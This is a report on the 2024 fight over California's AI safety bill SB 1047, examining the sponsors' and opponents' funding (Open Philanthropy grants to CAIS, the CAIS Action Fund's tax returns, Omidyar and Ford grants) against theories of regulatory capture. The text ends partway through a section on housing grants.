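# Money and Accusations of Capture in the Fight over California's SB 1047

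## What the bill proposed, who took sides, and what capture means

SB 1047, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it. Both houses of the legislature passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. The bill mattered well beyond the state because so much of the AI industry is there. Newsom (2024) wrote in his veto message that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California.

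The fight over the bill was partly about money. Opponents called the bill a product of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Part of the movement prioritizes catastrophic risks from AI. Opponents pointed out that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research charity whose lobbying arm promoted the bill, had received grants from Open Philanthropy, whose main funders are Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Supporters replied that technology companies and their investors had bought the bill's defeat. Each side was accusing the other of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to serve a private interest instead of the public.

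### What a developer would have had to do

The duties applied to the developer of a "covered model". The version of the bill sent to the governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further) also became a developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would set the compute thresholds, while the dollar thresholds would change only with inflation. No model was large enough to be covered while the legislature was debating the bill. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for a June hearing, estimated that the most advanced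 models of the day had used roughly a tenth of the necessary compute.

Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the capability for a "full shutdown", and write a safety and security protocol. The shutdown had to cover the training run, the model and its derivatives, but not copies outside the developer's control, such as those other people had downloaded. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for danger and when it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the Attorney General the full one on request.

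Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and could not release it if it posed an unreasonable risk of one. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and conduct by a model with little human oversight that would be a crime if a person did it, when either caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count. From 2026 an outside auditor would examine each developer every year. A senior officer would sign an annual statement of compliance, and the developer would have to report any safety incident within 72 hours.

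The Attorney General would enforce these duties in civil court. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30 percent for later violations. For a model just over the cost threshold, the maximum would be about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The Attorney General could also seek damages and court orders.

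The bill also protected whistleblowers, required operators of large computing clusters to check the identity of customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model, and planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve the state's updates to the compute thresholds. One seat was for the AI industry, one for the open-source community and one for an expert in AI safety. Members could not take instructions from anyone or hold a financial interest in a company the board regulated, so the drafters had considered the risk of capture after enactment, but the accusations concerned what happened before enactment.

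### From SB 294 to the veto

- September 2023: Wiener unveiled SB 294, an "intent bill". Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, explained that lawmakers use such bills to gather comment before they write the full text. The outline already tied its duties to training compute. The release named one group that had advised on it, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. SB 294 itself never became an AI law: by July 2024 the California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2024) had that number against a bill on health coverage.
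- 7 February 2024: Wiener introduced SB 1047 as a separate bill.
- May 2024: The Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1.
- June 2024: The Assembly's privacy committee took up a long list of amendments, among them mandatory outside audits.
- August 2024: Wiener accepted a further round. Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, an overview for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described the main changes. The amendments dropped a proposed regulatory division and the criminal penalties for perjury, limited what the Attorney General could do before any harm occurred, and asked developers for "reasonable care" where the original had demanded "reasonable assurance".
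- 28 and 29 August 2024: The Assembly passed the bill, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes the next day.
- 29 September 2024: Newsom vetoed it, objecting mainly that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people use them.

### The author, the sponsors and the opponents

In California, the legislator whose name is on a bill is called its author, as Micheli (2024) points out in *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills*, and the sponsor is whoever brought the author the idea or the language. Congress uses "sponsor" for the legislator instead. The California State Senate's *Glossary Of Terms* defines a sponsor as the legislator, private individual or group "who develops a measure and advocates its passage".

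*Sponsoring a Bill in the California Legislature* (LeBov and Micheli, 2023), a guide by two specialists in Sacramento lobbying, lists drafting the language, researching the problem and writing the fact sheet among a sponsor's usual tasks. The sponsor also looks for a legislator to act as author, negotiates with opponents and lobbies the governor's staff. The guide describes the sponsor and its lobbyist as, in effect, an extension of the legislator's office. So if an outside group wrote parts of SB 1047, it did what sponsors in California normally do, whether or not one approves of the custom. Being called a sponsor does not show how much of the text a group wrote.

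SB 1047 had three co-sponsors, which the Senate Judiciary Committee named in April in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The CAIS Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, and Encode Justice is a youth-led group that campaigns on AI policy. The third, Economic Security California Action, campaigns on economic inequality and corporate power, and its reasons sounded quite different from worries about rogue machines. When the bill passed, the group's director, Teri Olle, called for holding "Big Tech accountable for their outsized influence and unchecked power". Senator Scott Wiener's office published her statement in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

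By the June hearing, 39 organisations had registered support, counting the sponsors. Many were AI safety research groups, student societies and small startups, but the state council of the service workers' union SEIU also supported the bill. Another 19 organisations opposed the bill outright, and two more opposed it unless the legislature amended it. Nearly all the opponents were trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. They also included the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association, whose members do not train AI models. No leading AI developer appeared under its own name. These counts are a poor guide to how much each organisation cared or spent.

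Developers began to oppose the bill publicly over the summer, and by September Kohler listed Google, Meta and OpenAI among the companies that had mobilised against it. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024), investors joined them, notably the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator, which signed a letter with more than 130 founders warning that vague language could "kill California tech". The trade associations argued that the state should regulate risky uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and that developers would face liability for misuse they could not foresee. They still opposed the bill after the August amendments. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) told Assembly members that the bill was "fundamentally flawed" and that no fine-tuning would fix it.

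Supporters and opponents did not divide neatly by who would bear the bill's duties. Anthropic, which the bill would have regulated, proposed amendments, got some of them and then gave measured support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers, supported the bill. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford opposed it, as did two senior California Democrats in Congress, Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren. Several of these people's positions are hard to explain by financial interest, unless the interest is a less obvious one.

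### What scholars mean by capture

The economist George Stigler set out the classic version of the idea in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit, contrary to the usual view that governments regulate them to protect the public. Industries seek regulation because the state can give them things they cannot get in the market: subsidies, fixed prices, limits on substitutes and, above all, barriers to new competitors. In return, they offer votes and money. They tend to win because each firm has a great deal at stake, while the cost to any one consumer is too small to be worth learning about. Stigler tested the theory on occupational licensing and on state limits on truck weights, where the railways stood to gain from tight rules.

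Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked in federal regulation, added a second group to this account in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists support a ban on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, which gives politicians a respectable public reason to pass it. Bootleggers support the same ban because they profit when their competitors close for the day. The two groups need never meet, and the Baptists can be sincere. The investor Marc Andreessen applied the model to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), with safety advocates as the Baptists and the heads of large AI companies as the bootleggers. Yandle's model explains why such a coalition might succeed, but it isn't evidence that the bootleggers pay the Baptists or that the moral argument is wrong.

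Both theories are about firms that want regulation, but in the fight over SB 1047 the technology industry was accused of wanting less of it. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in their edited collection *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), call it "corrosive capture" when an industry weakens rules that would have served the public. They also complain that scholars diagnose capture far too easily. By their standard, an accuser must give some account of what the public interest required, then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, that the industry intended this, and that it did enough to bring it about.

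Later work drops the assumption that influence has to be bought. In the same collection, James Kwak describes "cultural capture" in financial regulation, in which officials come to share an industry's outlook because they identify with its people, look up to them or move in the same circles. Wendy Wagner's *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) describes how interest groups gain control by burying an agency in technical material that few outsiders have time to read. These ideas fit AI policy fairly well, since few legislative staff can judge a compute threshold without outside expertise. They apply to safety researchers on philanthropic grants as much as to company engineers. But they are hard to test, because an observer can't easily tell whether a senator has absorbed a donor's worldview or been persuaded by a good argument.

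### Telling capture from advocacy

An ideological donor does not fit the classic theory, because a foundation that pays for AI safety work is not a regulated firm and may make no money from the result. Ernesto Dal Bó's survey *Regulatory Capture* (2006) allows a broad definition, under which capture is any process by which special interests affect what the state does. That definition covers the donor, but it also covers every union, church and environmental charity that has hired a lobbyist, so on its own it is too broad to distinguish capture from ordinary lobbying.

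A more useful approach is to look for evidence of a payment, a request, a matching change in the bill's text, and a beneficiary. For a bill that died, the governor's decision counts in place of the change in the text.

| | Capture by regulated firms | Capture by an ideological donor | Ordinary advocacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment | Lobbying fees or political contributions from a firm or its trade group | Grants to groups that worked on the bill | Any of these |
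| Request | The firm asks for a provision, a deletion or a veto | The donor asks, or makes the grant conditional on the provision | A group asks on its own account |
| Matching change | The text or the decision follows the request | The text follows the donor's request | The text may or may not follow |
| Beneficiary | The firm, at the public's expense | The donor, through investments or by putting its own priorities in place of the public's | The public, or people whom the group openly represents |

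The evidence that is hard to find differs between the two sides. For a company that fought SB 1047, the payment and the benefit are easy to show, since it employed lobbyists and stood to avoid the bill's costs, but it is harder to tie a particular request to a particular result. That link is easier to show for a co-sponsor, whose job is to ask for provisions and get them into the text, so most of the argument has to be about where the money came from, whether the donor had any say in the provisions, and who gained. Timing also matters, because a grant that arrived after a provision was in print cannot have paid for it unless someone had promised the money earlier.

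Two of the June amendments show how the test works. An earlier version of the bill let developers exempt a model from most duties if, before training it, they could give reasonable assurance that it would lack hazardous capabilities. The Chamber of Commerce complained that this was a catch-22, because nobody can test a model that does not exist. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the complaint with approval and then proposed abolishing the exemption, which left every developer of a covered model with the full set of duties. The text changed after a paid lobby objected, but the change hardly helped the lobby's members.

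The shutdown rule is a closer case. The Chamber and open-source developers both objected that no company could switch off copies it had already given away, and the committee narrowed the duty to derivatives that the developer controlled. A paid lobby had asked for a change, the committee revised the text toward what it wanted, and companies that release their models openly, such as Meta, stood to gain. But the committee had a sensible public reason for the change, and unpaid critics had also asked for it. All four pieces of evidence can be present when a legislature has simply corrected a mistake, so Carpenter and Moss also ask whether the public lost anything.

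## How philanthropic money reached the bill's sponsors

Open Philanthropy published its grants to CAIS, so anyone can check them. It is much harder to find out whether that money, or other money from the same donors, reached the CAIS Action Fund, because US law lets a lobbying group keep its donors secret. The other two co-sponsors had different funders, who attracted far less attention.

### Open Philanthropy's grants to CAIS

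Open Philanthropy announced four grants to CAIS, all before Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The first, in November 2022, was $5,160,000 for general support, which CAIS could spend on any of its work. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* described that work as technical research and "field-building", or drawing more people into the subject.

The second grant, of $1,433,000, paid for a fellowship for philosophers, a workshop on adversarial robustness (how well models withstand inputs designed to fool them) and prizes for safety competitions at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* dates the award to February 2023. Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, usually paid the grants that Open Philanthropy recommended.

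In April 2023 CAIS received another $4,025,729 for general support. The last grant was $1,866,559 in October 2023. Open Philanthropy called it an "exit grant" that would cover about a year of operations. Funders use that term for a final payment to a group they plan to stop supporting.

The four grants total $12,485,288, which is more than the bill's critics alleged. Pirate Wires, a technology news site hostile to the bill, put the total at "around $10m" in July 2024. The policy analyst Dean Ball wrote in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* that CAIS had received "nearly $10m" by the time Wiener turned to it. Neither explained the figure. The two general support grants made before Wiener published his outline in September 2023 come to $9.2 million, or $10.6 million with the philosophy grant, so Ball's number is about right for that date. Pirate Wires' number is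 about a fifth too low for mid-2024.

CAIS depended heavily on this donor at first. The November grant alone equals 77 percent of its 2022 income, which Cause IQ, a compiler of nonprofit tax data, lists as $6,660,060. That dependence seems to have eased later. Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a profile also built from tax data, reports income of $10.2 million for the 2024 filing year, with no single funder providing half. It lists the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the National Philanthropic Trust among the main funders. Both manage donor-advised funds, accounts that let individuals give to charity through an intermediary, so their names reveal little about who gave the money.

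None of Open Philanthropy's grant descriptions mentions California or legislation. From April 2023, however, Open Philanthropy described CAIS as working on "research, field-building, and advocacy", so it knew that it was supporting a group that tried to influence policy. The exit grant came a month after Wiener's outline, and a year's operating money would have lasted until about the time of the veto. Open Philanthropy therefore helped to keep CAIS running for most or all of the period in which CAIS's affiliate worked on SB 1047. The payment is documented, but it was not a request for any provision. A funder that is ending its support also has less influence over a grantee than one that is about to decide on a renewal.

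### Why CAIS needed a separate lobbying arm

CAIS is a 501(c)(3), a charity under federal tax law. Donors can deduct their gifts to charities, and in return Congress limits how much charities may lobby. By default, lobbying must not be a "substantial part" of a charity's activities, which the law doesn't define precisely. Most charities can instead choose a clearer test based on spending. They may then spend on lobbying 20 percent of the first $500,000 of their annual budget, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000 and 5 percent of the rest, with total lobbying spending capped at $1 million. They can use no more than a quarter of this allowance to urge the public to contact legislators. Charities may not support or oppose candidates at all.

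A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, may lobby without limit for its stated purpose. It may also do some election work, if this isn't its main activity. Its donors get no charitable deduction. In *Regan v. Taxation With Representation* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld limits on lobbying by charities, reasoning that Congress need not subsidise it, and noted that a charity could set up a 501(c)(4) affiliate to lobby. Many American advocacy groups include both a charity and a 501(c)(4), as does the group behind Economic Security California Action.

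The spending test would have allowed CAIS roughly $510,000 of lobbying a year, based on Impala's figure of $7.2 million for the charity's operating budget. The Action Fund paid outside lobbyists almost exactly that much in 2024, not counting its own staff. So CAIS could have lobbied for SB 1047 without the Action Fund, but not on the same scale.

A private foundation such as Good Ventures may give general support to a charity that lobbies, but it faces a penalty tax if it earmarks a grant for lobbying. Even if Tuna and Moskovitz had wanted to fund lobbying for SB 1047, their foundation would have had good reason not to say so in its grant descriptions. The absence of SB 1047 from those descriptions is therefore weak evidence that the two had no such aim.

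### The Action Fund's money

In its tax return for 2023, which Intellispect reproduces, the Action Fund reported that it had formed that July, raised $718,870 and spent $139,139. It paid nothing to outside lobbyists. Dan Hendrycks, the AI researcher who directs CAIS, worked five hours a week as its unpaid president.

The Fund's income then grew about fivefold. According to its 2024 return, published by Siviq, it received $3,532,366 in contributions in the year of SB 1047, plus $44,787 in interest and other investment income. It spent $2,394,762, including $501,237 on outside lobbyists, $476,914 on lawyers, $765,098 on other services and $570,202 on its four employees. It ended the year with $1.76 million in hand, so a lack of money did not hold back its campaign. The return lists SB 1047 as a bill the Fund co-sponsored, but the Fund also worked on federal policy and did not break down its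 spending by bill.

The public data contain only the word "RESTRICTED" where the return would list large donors. Since 2020, federal rules have allowed a 501(c)(4) to withhold its donors' names even from the tax authorities, so a leak or a better database might not reveal them either. The returns show that at the end of each year the Fund held no money with donor conditions attached, such as a requirement to spend it on a particular project, but a donor could still have made informal requests.

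The Fund's 2023 return reported $0 in contributions from "related organizations", but this doesn't rule out money from CAIS. Tax law generally treats two nonprofits as related only if one controls the other or the same people control both, and sharing a president isn't enough. In 2024 the Fund reported that it had no related organisation, although it gave CAIS's website as its own. A grant from CAIS would then count as an ordinary contribution. The Fund also received $98,798 in donated services or facilities in 2024, from a donor it did not identify.

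The Action Fund's tax returns came too late to inform the debate. In June 2024 InfluenceWatch's *Center for AI Safety (CAIS)* noted that the Fund had not yet filed one. According to Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*, the tax authorities received the first return on 15 November 2024, about seven weeks after the veto. The Fund signed its 2024 return a year later. While the legislature was considering the bill, critics could therefore see Open Philanthropy's grants to the charity but not even the size of the lobbying group's budget. That may be why they wrote about the charity's money as if it belonged to the lobbying group.

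### Who approached whom

Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, said in a May 2024 podcast interview (The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*) that CAIS had been getting many inquiries from policymakers, including Wiener, and had created the Fund partly to do more direct policy work. He added that charities cannot do such work, which overstates the rule. Wiener published his outline, SB 294, and approached the Action Fund and the other co-sponsors for help in turning it into a full bill.

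Two months later, Calvin gave Pirate Wires a different order of events, saying that CAIS had created the Fund after Wiener "approached us about being a co-sponsor". Pirate Wires then amended its article to say that Wiener contacted CAIS, CAIS set up the Fund, and Wiener then asked the Fund to co-sponsor. The amended version matches Calvin's first account. His statement to Pirate Wires, taken literally, puts the request to co-sponsor before the Fund existed.

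| | May 2024 podcast | Statement to Pirate Wires, July 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wiener's first contact with CAIS | An inquiry, one of many from policymakers | A request to co-sponsor |
| Reason for creating the Fund | Partly the many inquiries | Not given |
| Request to co-sponsor | After the outline appeared | Before the Fund existed |

The known dates fit the first account more easily. The Fund formed in July 2023 and hired its executive director in September, the month Wiener released the outline. At the time, his office named only the Alignment Research Center as an adviser. The second account would require Wiener to have secured a co-sponsor at least two months before he published anything. That is possible, since California sponsors often propose the idea for a bill. Both accounts could be true if Wiener raised the subject with CAIS in general terms in early 2023 and asked again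 once the Fund existed.

The second account suggests that the Action Fund was created for one senator's bill, while the first describes it as a general policy arm that took on the bill later. In both accounts Wiener made the approach, which counts against the theory that donors sought a legislator to carry their text. But both accounts come from an employee of the sponsor.

People worried about AI may well have persuaded Wiener before he ever called CAIS, through contact that leaves no financial trace. After the veto, the writer Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, recounted on his blog Astral Codex Ten that someone had asked his ex-girlfriend to explain AI risk to a state senator, who took it to heart. He also quoted a New York Times report that Wiener had attended "A.I. salons" in San Francisco. Influence of this kind is closer to what Kwak calls cultural capture, or simply to persuasion,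 than to anything a grant could buy.

### Who funded Encode Justice

Sneha Revanur founded Encode Justice in 2020 as a high school student in San Jose. The group first campaigned on the use of algorithms in criminal justice, and its main early funder was Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam. InfluenceWatch, a site run by a conservative research group, lists the funders that Encode Justice named on its website in October 2023: Omidyar Network, America's Promise Alliance, the We Are Family Foundation, the Princeton Prize in Race Relations and individual donors. None of the named organisations is part of the effective altruism movement.

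Encode Justice was then legally a project of Future Incubator, which handles administration for youth groups. Such projects don't normally file their own tax returns, so Encode Justice's budget during the campaign is hard to establish.

The group, now called Encode, has since gained donors whose main concern is catastrophic risk. Encode's *Donate* page lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. It also lists funders with broader interests, such as the Heising-Simons Foundation and Prince Harry and Meghan Markle's Archewell Foundation, but gives no dates or amounts. Future of Life Institute's *Encode* (2025) describes a $250,000 grant for general support, published in February 2025. That was four months after the veto, so the grant could have paid for work on SB 1047 only if the institute had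 promised it earlier. The date of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's first gift is unknown, and it could have come before or during the campaign.

Encode refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives of frontier AI companies, but accepts donations from those companies' ordinary employees. The policy has no rule about investors. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who provides most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money, was an early investor in Anthropic. That gives him a financial interest in how AI is regulated, though it is not obvious that he would gain from more regulation.

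### Who funded Economic Security California Action

Economic Security California Action belongs to a national pair of organisations, the charity Economic Security Project and its 501(c)(4) lobbying organisation, Economic Security Project Action. The two share staff. ProPublica's *Economic Security Project Action Inc* shows that in 2024 the lobbying organisation paid Teri Olle, the California director, $107,602, and a related organisation, presumably the charity, paid her another $71,734. The lobbying organisation's revenue rose from $2.5 million in 2023 to $4.6 million in 2024. As with the CAIS Action Fund, its tax returns don't publicly name its donors.

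Chris Hughes, who co-founded Facebook with Moskovitz, chairs the board of Economic Security Project Action. Two of the three co-sponsors therefore had links to early Facebook fortunes, but the two men's giving has little else in common. According to InfluenceWatch's *Economic Security Project Action*, the organisation began as a campaign for cash payments to people on low incomes, and Hughes later worked to break up Facebook.

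The charity discloses more about its donors than its lobbying arm does. Economic Security Project's *Our Supporters* names everyone who gave it $5,000 or more in 2024, except for two anonymous donors. Hughes and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation each gave at least $1 million, as did the Ballmer Group, which manages the giving of former Microsoft chief executive Steve Ballmer and his wife Connie. The Gates Foundation gave between $500,000 and $1 million. Much of this money came from technology fortunes, but neither Open Philanthropy nor Good Ventures appears on the list or in Economic Security Project's *Funding Disclosure* for September 2022. One of the anonymous donors gave at least $500,000, so the lists cannot completely rule out an effective altruist donor.

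Omidyar Network has funded the lobbying organisation directly. In late 2025, Pluribus News' *Omidyar Network funding pro-regulation groups to counter Big Tech lobbying* listed the organisation among the California groups and companies that had received more than $10 million in total from the network over roughly the previous 18 months. The article gave no amount or date for the grant, which may have come after the veto. Olle praised the network for bringing advocates together and "then trusting us to lead".

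The co-sponsor's funding fairly closely matches one part of the bill, the public computing cluster called CalCompute. Alexander wrote that the group came up with CalCompute and that someone had apparently made a deal to combine its wishes with those of the safety groups. In November 2023, three months before SB 1047 appeared, the Ford Foundation approved $1 million for the affiliated charity, partly to explore "public options" that use public resources to shape markets. A state computing cluster is a good example. Rockefeller Foundation's *Economic Security Project* records another $100,000 for a meeting about publicly available AI resources, but that grant began on 1 September 2024, just after the bill passed.

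The stated purpose of Ford's grant is closer to a provision of SB 1047 than the stated purpose of any Open Philanthropy grant to CAIS. But the evidence is too thin to say that Ford paid to get CalCompute into the bill. The grant went to the charity, and its description mentions neither AI nor California. Ordinary advocacy explains the match at least as well, with a group that had long held an idea finding a funder who liked it and then a senator willing to put it in his bill.

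### Funders that the supporters shared

Omidyar Network is the clearest example of a funder linked to more than one co-sponsor. It gave early support to Encode Justice and a grant to Economic Security Project Action. It also contributes to the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund, which pools money from several foundations and has also supported Encode Justice. Adam Kovacevich, head of the Chamber of Progress, one of the trade groups that opposed SB 1047, complained to Pluribus News that Omidyar Network finances many nonprofits that then form an echo chamber. In the same article, Anamitra Deb, a senior vice president at the network, acknowledged its billionaire backing but called the money "tiny drops in the bucket" compared with what the industry could spend.

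Omidyar Network also has a stake in the industry, having bought nearly 50,000 Anthropic shares in 2024 together with the Ford and Nathan Cummings foundations. Two funders of the Economic Security groups therefore owned part of a company the bill would have regulated. No evidence connects the shares to their grants to those groups.

The organisations that only registered support overlapped more with CAIS in their funding. Open Philanthropy was a major funder of Redwood Research, a safety laboratory in Berkeley. The Future of Life Institute's money came from other wealthy people. Its largest gift came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and Tallinn was one of its founders. A legislator who counted these groups as independent supporters would have overestimated how broad the support was, since a few wealthy people paid for much of the AI safety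 field. But groups that already agree tend to attract the same funders, so shared money doesn't show that a donor told any of them to support the bill.

Other overlaps in funding do not show a connection between the groups. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation gave to both CAIS and the Economic Security Project, but it passes on gifts for many unconnected clients.

The table lists the main payments. "Documented" means that the donor or recipient disclosed the payment, not that the money funded work on SB 1047.

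| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Date | Restriction | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open Philanthropy | CAIS | $5,160,000 | November 2022 | None (general support) | Documented |
| Open Philanthropy | CAIS | $1,433,000 | February 2023 | Fellowship, workshop and prizes | Documented |
| Open Philanthropy | CAIS | $4,025,729 | April 2023 | None (general support) | Documented |
| Open Philanthropy | CAIS | $1,866,559 | October 2023 | None (exit grant for about a year's operations) | Documented |
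| Undisclosed | CAIS Action Fund | $718,870 | 2023 | None outstanding at year's end | Amount documented, donors unknown |
| Undisclosed | CAIS Action Fund | $3,532,366 | 2024 | None outstanding at year's end | Amount documented, donors unknown |
| CAIS | CAIS Action Fund | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown whether any payment took place |
| Omidyar Network | Encode Justice | Unknown | By October 2023 | Unknown | Donor documented |
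| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Encode | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Donor documented, timing unknown |
| Future of Life Institute | Encode | $250,000 | February 2025 | None (general support) | Documented, after the veto |
| Undisclosed | Economic Security Project Action | $4,389,893 | 2024 | Unknown | Amount documented, most donors unknown |
| Omidyar Network | Economic Security Project Action | Unknown | About 2024 or 2025 | Unknown | Donor documented, timing unknown |
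| Chris Hughes | Economic Security Project | At least $1 million | 2024 | Unknown | Documented; benefit to the California group inferred |
| Ford Foundation | Economic Security Project | $1,000,000 | November 2023 | Learning community and work on public options | Documented; link to CalCompute inferred |

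## The charge that effective altruist donors wrote the bill

Open Philanthropy's grants to CAIS are documented. Several of the bill's opponents also claimed that CAIS had written SB 1047, and that a few rich donors had therefore in effect bought a law. Journalists had already made a similar complaint about Washington, where Open Philanthropy's money reached people working inside government.

### The precedent in Washington

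In October 2023, a month after Wiener published his outline, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), who summarised the report for Fortune, wrote that the organisation was "covertly wielding influence across Washington" and had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

Open Philanthropy was also the first funder of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains people with technical expertise and helps them find one- or two-year policy placements. The Chronicle of Philanthropy found that most Horizon fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology. Federal law lets such nonprofits pay the salaries of fellows working in government. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*,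 Horizon placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. Horizon said it did not screen applicants for ideology and that the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals".

"Covertly" is too strong for the funding itself. Open Philanthropy published the names of all 15 people in the first class of its own fellowship, which covered AI and biosecurity. But a voter who called a senator's office would have had no obvious way to find out who paid its AI adviser.

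In early 2024, Borderlon reported in Politico's *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* that CAIS and the similarly named Center for AI Policy had registered their first federal lobbyists in late 2023. Each spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of that year. If the CAIS figure refers to the Action Fund, it was most of what the Fund spent in 2023. The article also reported that the RAND Corporation, a think tank that played a key role in drafting President Biden's executive order on AI, had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023. Critics complained that talk of extinction was raising barriers for small AI companies and distracting from discrimination and job losses.

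Opponents of SB 1047 saw the same pattern in Sacramento, where a donor had paid for experts and a legislator had relied on them. One difference is that neither of the Pirate Wires articles criticizing the bill's backers alleged that a donor paid anyone in Wiener's office. Any influence had to pass through a sponsor, whose name and position were public.

### The argument in Pirate Wires

Ball gave the fullest version of the charge as the bill neared its final votes. He wrote that after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, policymakers felt they had to do something about AI but did not know what. According to Ball, almost all the groups then working on AI policy came from the effective altruist community and depended on its money, and legislators turned to them "if only because they were the only ones who showed up".

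In Washington, Ball continued, other experts soon caught up. From the autumn of 2023, the Senate held forums with more than 150 participants, including people who doubted the catastrophic risks. Its working group's report in May 2024 largely advised against rushing into burdensome rules for AI models. Ball saw no similar process in Sacramento. In his account, Wiener went to CAIS instead, and CAIS and Hendrycks "drafted the bill in all but name".

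Ball then gave two reasons why Wiener kept defending the bill against investors, prominent academics and senior members of his own party. Effective altruists had known Wiener for years through housing policy, and California legislators believed they had to regulate technology because Congress would not. Ball also suspected that the drafters wanted power for themselves, since people who help write rules are often well placed to get jobs enforcing them.

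Brian Chau, who ran a group that lobbied against AI regulation, made the charge more bluntly after the August amendments. In *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, published in From the New World, he called SB 1047 "a bill that serves only AI Doom's billionaire donors" and said that those donors paid the salaries at CAIS. The remark about salaries is fair, since general support grants pay for staff. "Only" is wrong, because Economic Security California Action and the service workers' union had their own reasons to support the bill. Chau also claimed to be stating outright what Representative Lofgren had only implied, but the passage he quoted does not mention donors. In it, Lofgren objected to the bill's weak evidence, its arbitrary thresholds and its effect on open-source developers.

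### Who wrote the text

CAIS clearly had a large part in drafting the bill. In a Fortune news report, *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, Goldman (2024) described Hendrycks as "playing a big role" in the drafting. Calvin described a smaller role for the sponsors. Asked on the May 2024 podcast whether "the author" meant Wiener, he said that the sponsors had provided technical advice and that Wiener and his staff "made the final call on all of the inclusions". Pirate Wires quoted this answer and wondered whether the difference was semantic.

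Calvin's account and Ball's can both be true, though Calvin had an interest in playing down his employer's role. A sponsor can write most of a bill's words while the legislator decides which to keep. Such drafting is routine for a bill's sponsor in California, and this sponsor was openly named, so the phrase "in all but name" wrongly makes the work sound secret.

Parts of the bill came from elsewhere, including the link to training compute in Wiener's outline and, it seems, CalCompute. Legislators then rewrote much of the text in June and August, partly in response to opponents. Those changes also weaken Ball's contrast with Washington, since legislators in Sacramento did listen to critics, though later than he would have liked. CAIS may well have written most of the February bill, but it did not write everything in the version that reached the governor. Ball answered that the amendments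 had left the basic structure alone, which is largely true of the duties and the liability.

The evidence of influence on the bill is much weaker for the donors than for CAIS. Neither Ball nor Pirate Wires cited a message, a meeting or a grant condition through which Open Philanthropy asked for any provision. They inferred its influence from the grants. The grants are a reasonable ground for suspicion, but Open Philanthropy made its exit grant to CAIS before Wiener introduced SB 1047.

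### Housing grants and enforcement jobs

Ball's claim about housing is based on grants to the YIMBY ("yes in my back yard") movement, which campaigns for more home building. He wrote that Open Philanthropy had given the movement around $5 million by late 2023, and that $500,000 of that had gone to California YIMBY by the time the group sponsored Wiener's SB 10. That bill, which Newsom signed in 2021, made it easier for cities to allow small apartment buildings.

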